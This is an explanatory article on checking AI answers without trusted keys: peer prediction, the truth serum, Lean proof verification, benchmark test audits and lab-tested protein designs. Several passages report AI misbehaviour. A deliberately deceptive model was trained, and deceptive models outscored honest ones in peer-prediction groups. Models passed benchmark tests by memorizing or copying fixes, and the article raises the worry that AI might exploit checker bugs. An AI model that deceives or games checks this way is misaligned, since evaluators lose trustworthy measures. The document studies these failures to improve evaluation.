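In another test, the methods had to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as real data might be. Only the classifier trained on comparing numbers did well, and only with the larger of two models. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. Combining several methods helped in some of the tests but solved none of the problems reliably. These results don't rule out better versions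 of easy-to-hard training, since comparing numbers is a very narrow task. However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues warn in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that training on easy examples works less well when the hard ones are different enough.

### Rewarding answers for what they reveal about others

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, describes the original 2005 method, which scores each report by how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If everyone starts with the same beliefs and the others report honestly, each person does best by reporting honestly too, even though nobody ever learns the true answer.

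Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. A person who chooses answer k receives:

score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of people who chose k and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. In the second part, y_j is this person's own prediction of the share who chose j. This part is zero if all of the person's predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

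Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) describes ten people who choose between two paintings. Seven prefer A and three prefer B. If A's supporters predict that 80% will choose A, and B's supporters predict that 60% will, the geometric mean of the predictions is 73% for A and 25% for B. Choosing A then scores ln(0.70/0.73), or about −0.05, and choosing B scores ln(0.30/0.25), or about +0.20.

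A's supporters didn't know the result when they answered, so they couldn't have known that lying would earn them more. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who prefers A expects it to be more popular than the average person will predict, and therefore expects to earn more by choosing it. The truth serum compares an answer's actual popularity with its predicted popularity to reward honesty, and the surprisingly popular rule uses the same comparison to pick an answer.

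The truth serum rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so a validator who believes a wrong answer still does best, on average, by giving it. It would be more useful for paying validators, since a bonus for matching the answer key encourages them to repeat mistakes they expect the author to have made. But its guarantee is for large groups, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a proof that it can fail with three respondents, about the number of experts who check a typical benchmark question.

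The same paper used the truth serum as a training reward, to make models less likely to tell users what they want to hear. It describes a case where all the responses had converged on one option but the predictions still allowed for others. If everyone chooses A and the average prediction for A is 70%, each response earns ln(1/0.7), or +0.36, even though the answers no longer carry any information. Peer prediction has this weakness in general, because a group that always gives the same answer can earn as much as an honest one.

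Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to free-form answers from language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely another model's answer A_t is, before and after reading the answer A_s that is to receive the score:

score of A_s = log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

They add this up over all the other answers and experts. If reading A_s raises the probability of A_t from 10% to 30%, A_s gains ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probability falls to 5%, A_s loses about 0.7. The expert only has to know whether one answer makes another less surprising, not which answer is right.

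To test this, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the expert, worked less well. In a separate test, judges did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was over 100 times.

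Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it has just read, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and loses more points. A strong expert can work out much of the answer alone. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Even 0.19 is low, so the scores are more useful for comparing models over many questions than for deciding whether one disputed answer is right.

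The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

Shared mistakes are a problem here too. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. The method was more resistant to this with a much smaller expert, but the proof of honesty covers only one participant deviating at a time, not several colluding. Models that learned the same misconception from the same textbooks could have a similar effect without colluding, because each one's wrong answer would help to predict the others'.

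### Where researchers still used trusted answers

Methods that train without a key can still depend on one for their design and testing.

| Method | Trusted answers used in training | Trusted answers used for selection and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong (Burns and colleagues) | To create the weak supervisor and the ceiling | To score students, many times during development |
| Easy-to-hard (Hase and colleagues) | Easy questions, plus hard ones for the comparison model | To score hard questions |
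| Easy-to-hard grader (Sun and colleagues) | Levels 1–3 only | To score all levels and choose the best version of each model |
| ICM (Wen and colleagues) | None | To score the trained models |
| Peer prediction (Qiu and colleagues) | None in the recovery training | To measure accuracy and compare experts |

Choosing a method by its score on the answer key can make the method look better than it would be on new questions. Burns and colleagues limited this risk by keeping their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development. Wen and colleagues found their results suspiciously good, so they deleted the labels from the data files and ran the algorithm again. For peer prediction, Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a few tasks with known answers, which is sensible because one of their experts gave higher scores to worse answers.

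Errors in the key don't necessarily distort PGR. On two-option questions, random errors shrink both differences in the formula by the same proportion, which leaves PGR unchanged. Errors that reflect a misconception the supervisor shares do distort it. Suppose the key has such errors on 10 of 100 questions, and a ceiling model trained on the key learns the misconception too. The student gives the true answer to all 10 and scores the same as the ceiling model on the other 90. Graded against the key, the student scores 10 points below the ceiling model, although it is actually 10 points more accurate.

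| | Right on the 90 sound questions | Matches the 10 wrong keys | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 54 | 10 | 64 | 54 |
| Student | 72 | 0 | 72 | 82 |
| Ceiling model | 72 | 10 | 82 | 72 |

The student is the most accurate of the three, but its measured PGR is only (72 − 64) / (82 − 64), or 44%. A developer who chose methods by PGR would reject the method that corrected the misconception.

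When nobody can answer the questions, a method can't be given even a distorted score. Canavan and colleagues give the example of an unsupervised method used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method had learned to detect something else, there might be no sign of it until serious harm had occurred. They recommend testing such methods on data with the same difficulties as the real task, such as rare violations, misleading cues and cases with no clear answer, because a high score on a benchmark without these difficulties is weak evidence of how a method would handle them.

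## Replacing expert opinion with proofs, tests and experiments

Even when a model is trained without an answer key, researchers need trusted answers to check whether the training worked. For some tasks, they can get those answers without relying on expert opinion. A computer can check every step of a proof or run a program on test inputs, and a laboratory experiment can show whether a new protein does what its designer intended.

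### What a proof checker verifies

A formal proof spells out an argument in enough detail for a computer to check each step against the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean as the most popular system among mathematicians for checking such proofs. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that anyone can reuse. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if even one step doesn't, even if an expert would find the proof convincing.

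A valid proof of a statement shows that it is true, and a valid proof of its negation shows that it is false. A rejected proof leaves the question open, because someone can write an invalid proof of a true statement.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to get through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks:

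1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and produced the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

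Only the check of the formal statement depended on expert judgement, and the rest takes little computing time to repeat. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. The full comparison needs a computer with about 100 GB of memory.

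Checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Running several checkers helps for the same reason as asking several experts, and it also assumes that they don't share a mistake. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, reduces the need for that assumption because it comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement.

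### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

A number theorist can compare this Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis with the textbook version in a minute, although they also have to trust Mathlib's definition of the function ζ. The condition s ≠ 1 may look odd, because ζ is normally undefined at 1. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ a value at 1, and the statement has to exclude that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so the statement couldn't have been tailored to one.

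Formal statements can easily go wrong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a plausible but false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a meaningful statement, though the mistake would come to light because nobody could prove it.

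Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the writer corrected the problem with zero but accidentally required c to be smaller than a. Then cⁿ would always be smaller than aⁿ, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports that the best evidence for the statement's accuracy is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so unprovable, but a proof doesn't rule out a mistake that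 made the theorem easier to prove.

A paper may also come with valid Lean code for a result other than its main theorem. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers included 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. But if a benchmark's builders had accepted any checked code as proof of the main theorem, about 13% of the resulting labels would have had no formal evidence behind them.

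Most of the work in formal verification used to be writing the proofs. According to Hales, the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise, whereas Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Formal proofs might therefore have prevented many of the errors that Epoch AI later corrected in FrontierMath, but someone would still have had to check that each formal statement matched the question.

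### How hidden tests stand in for correctness

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a popular family of benchmarks uses such tests. Each task comes from a real problem in an open-source project that a programmer has since fixed. The model sees the description of the problem and the old code, but not the tests. Its solution must pass some tests that the old code failed and others that the old code passed, which check that nothing else has broken.

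Unlike a proof, tests cover only some of the possible inputs. If a faulty program gives the wrong output on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the fault is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a fault on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests miss it 37% of the time.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check all three problems that the original fix dealt with, but the description covers only one.

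Expert review didn't keep faulty tasks out of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, each of which three engineers had reviewed independently. It later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the tasks it didn't audit.

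Models that have memorized the original fix can still pass such tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included information from the project's release notes.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286.

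In the agent review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran the tests and investigated why models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the original fix before seeing the automated analysis, and referred disagreements for further investigation.

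| | Agent review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose tests could accept an incomplete solution | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI combined these results into an estimate of about 30%. When the agent review assigned a type of fault, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in 74% of cases. This measures agreement on what was wrong with a task. The totals imply that the two reviews agreed on whether a task was broken at all for 57% to 83% of the flagged tasks. OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task.

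The true share of broken tasks may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. This kind of filter is especially likely to miss tests that accept incomplete solutions, since a bad solution that passes looks like a success.

Models' scores also suggest that many broken tasks were passable. The best model had passed 80.3% of tasks. If 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. The tests may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

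Using a working program as the specification can avoid a mismatch between description and tests. In ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta, a model can run a program but not read its code, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that each test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program. Nobody has to decide what the right output is, but a model that corrects a bug in the original may lose credit for doing so.

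Tests are also a poor measure of whether code is easy to maintain. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, therefore brings back expert opinion by adding criteria written by experienced open-source maintainers, who judge whether a project should accept the code. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset.

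### Experiments as labels

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to bind to five target proteins. The company Onava made and tested 322 designs. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reports that 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, with 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes on the five targets. Binding detected in the laboratory shows that a design worked, whether or not specialists expected it to.

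It is less clear how much the result reflects the model's ability. More than half of the successes came from one target, so the overall rate depends heavily on which targets OpenAI chose. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 10.9% with a 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, but those tests used a partly different set of targets. Specialised models also supplied the sequences and selected the candidates for OpenAI's tests, so the experiment didn't measure GPT-6.2's ability alone.

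Binding is only one requirement for a useful medicine. Later tests would have to show that a protein is stable, safe and biologically active, and that it doesn't bind to the wrong molecules. For example, Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes a separate test of whether proteins that bind PD-L1, a target in cancer treatment, restored signalling in immune cells.

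Laboratories can disagree too. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two companies, without seeing each other's data, tested proteins that Anthropic's models had designed. Their results agreed on 1,099 of the 1,235 designs that both measured (89%, kappa 0.71). The companies had made the proteins differently and used different criteria for binding, so some disagreement was likely even if both worked carefully.

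The raw measurements helped settle some of these cases. One laboratory's data suggested that a design bound a virus protein, but the same signal appeared with an unrelated protein, so the researchers attributed it to the instrument. They combined the two sets of results using a fixed rule and reviewed 14 difficult cases individually. They wrote the rule after both companies had reported. The final count was 354 successes among 1,320 designs, compared with 336 by one company's classification alone, so these decisions had little effect on the overall rate.

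A negative result can also have several causes. That company couldn't produce 61 of the designs and counted them as failures to bind. Another 120 designs gave no usable result at either laboratory because the target protein clumped together.

Experimental labels are expensive. When a model worked on one target at a time, Anthropic budgeted $10,000 of computing per target, or about $333 for each of the 30 designs. That $333 doesn't cover making or testing the proteins, but it is already more than the roughly $200 it cost to write and check a GPQA question. Experiments that build on each other also take longer. When OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to improve protein production, the model needed the results of each batch to plan the next, over six rounds.

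### Comparing the three, and what they leave out

| | Formal proof | Software tests | Laboratory experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Writing the proof and checking long definitions | Writing and auditing the tests | Materials, equipment and failed attempts |
| Delay once the work is ready to check | Minutes to hours, even for very long proofs | Usually seconds to minutes | Often days or weeks |
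| Coverage | Every case that the formal statement includes | The inputs and behaviour that someone chose to test | The samples and conditions that the laboratory used |
| Human judgement needed | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one | Whether the tests match the task | Whether the measurement is reliable and answers the question |

In each case, experts have a smaller task than judging the whole answer. Their work is reduced most when the statement is short and the proof is long, as with the Riemann hypothesis. It is reduced least when the measurement is only loosely related to the question, as when researchers use a binding test to judge a possible medicine.

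Some questions have no result that a computer or laboratory can check. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best possible experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard both to produce and to verify. Jiao's team instead had an AI design experiments with a protein that glows green, which gave a fast and clear signal. The signal can show that one experiment worked better than another, but not that it was the best possible.

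Experiments can't settle what caused a historical event, because nobody can rerun the Bronze Age without the drought to see whether the palaces would have survived. Even in mathematics, some statements can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms, and a proof checker can't measure a theorem's importance.

Other questions, such as which of two professional presentations is better or whether a patient should start a drug now, depend partly on what people value. A clinical trial can measure how often the drug helps and how often it causes side effects, but it can't determine how much discomfort a particular patient should accept for the benefit.
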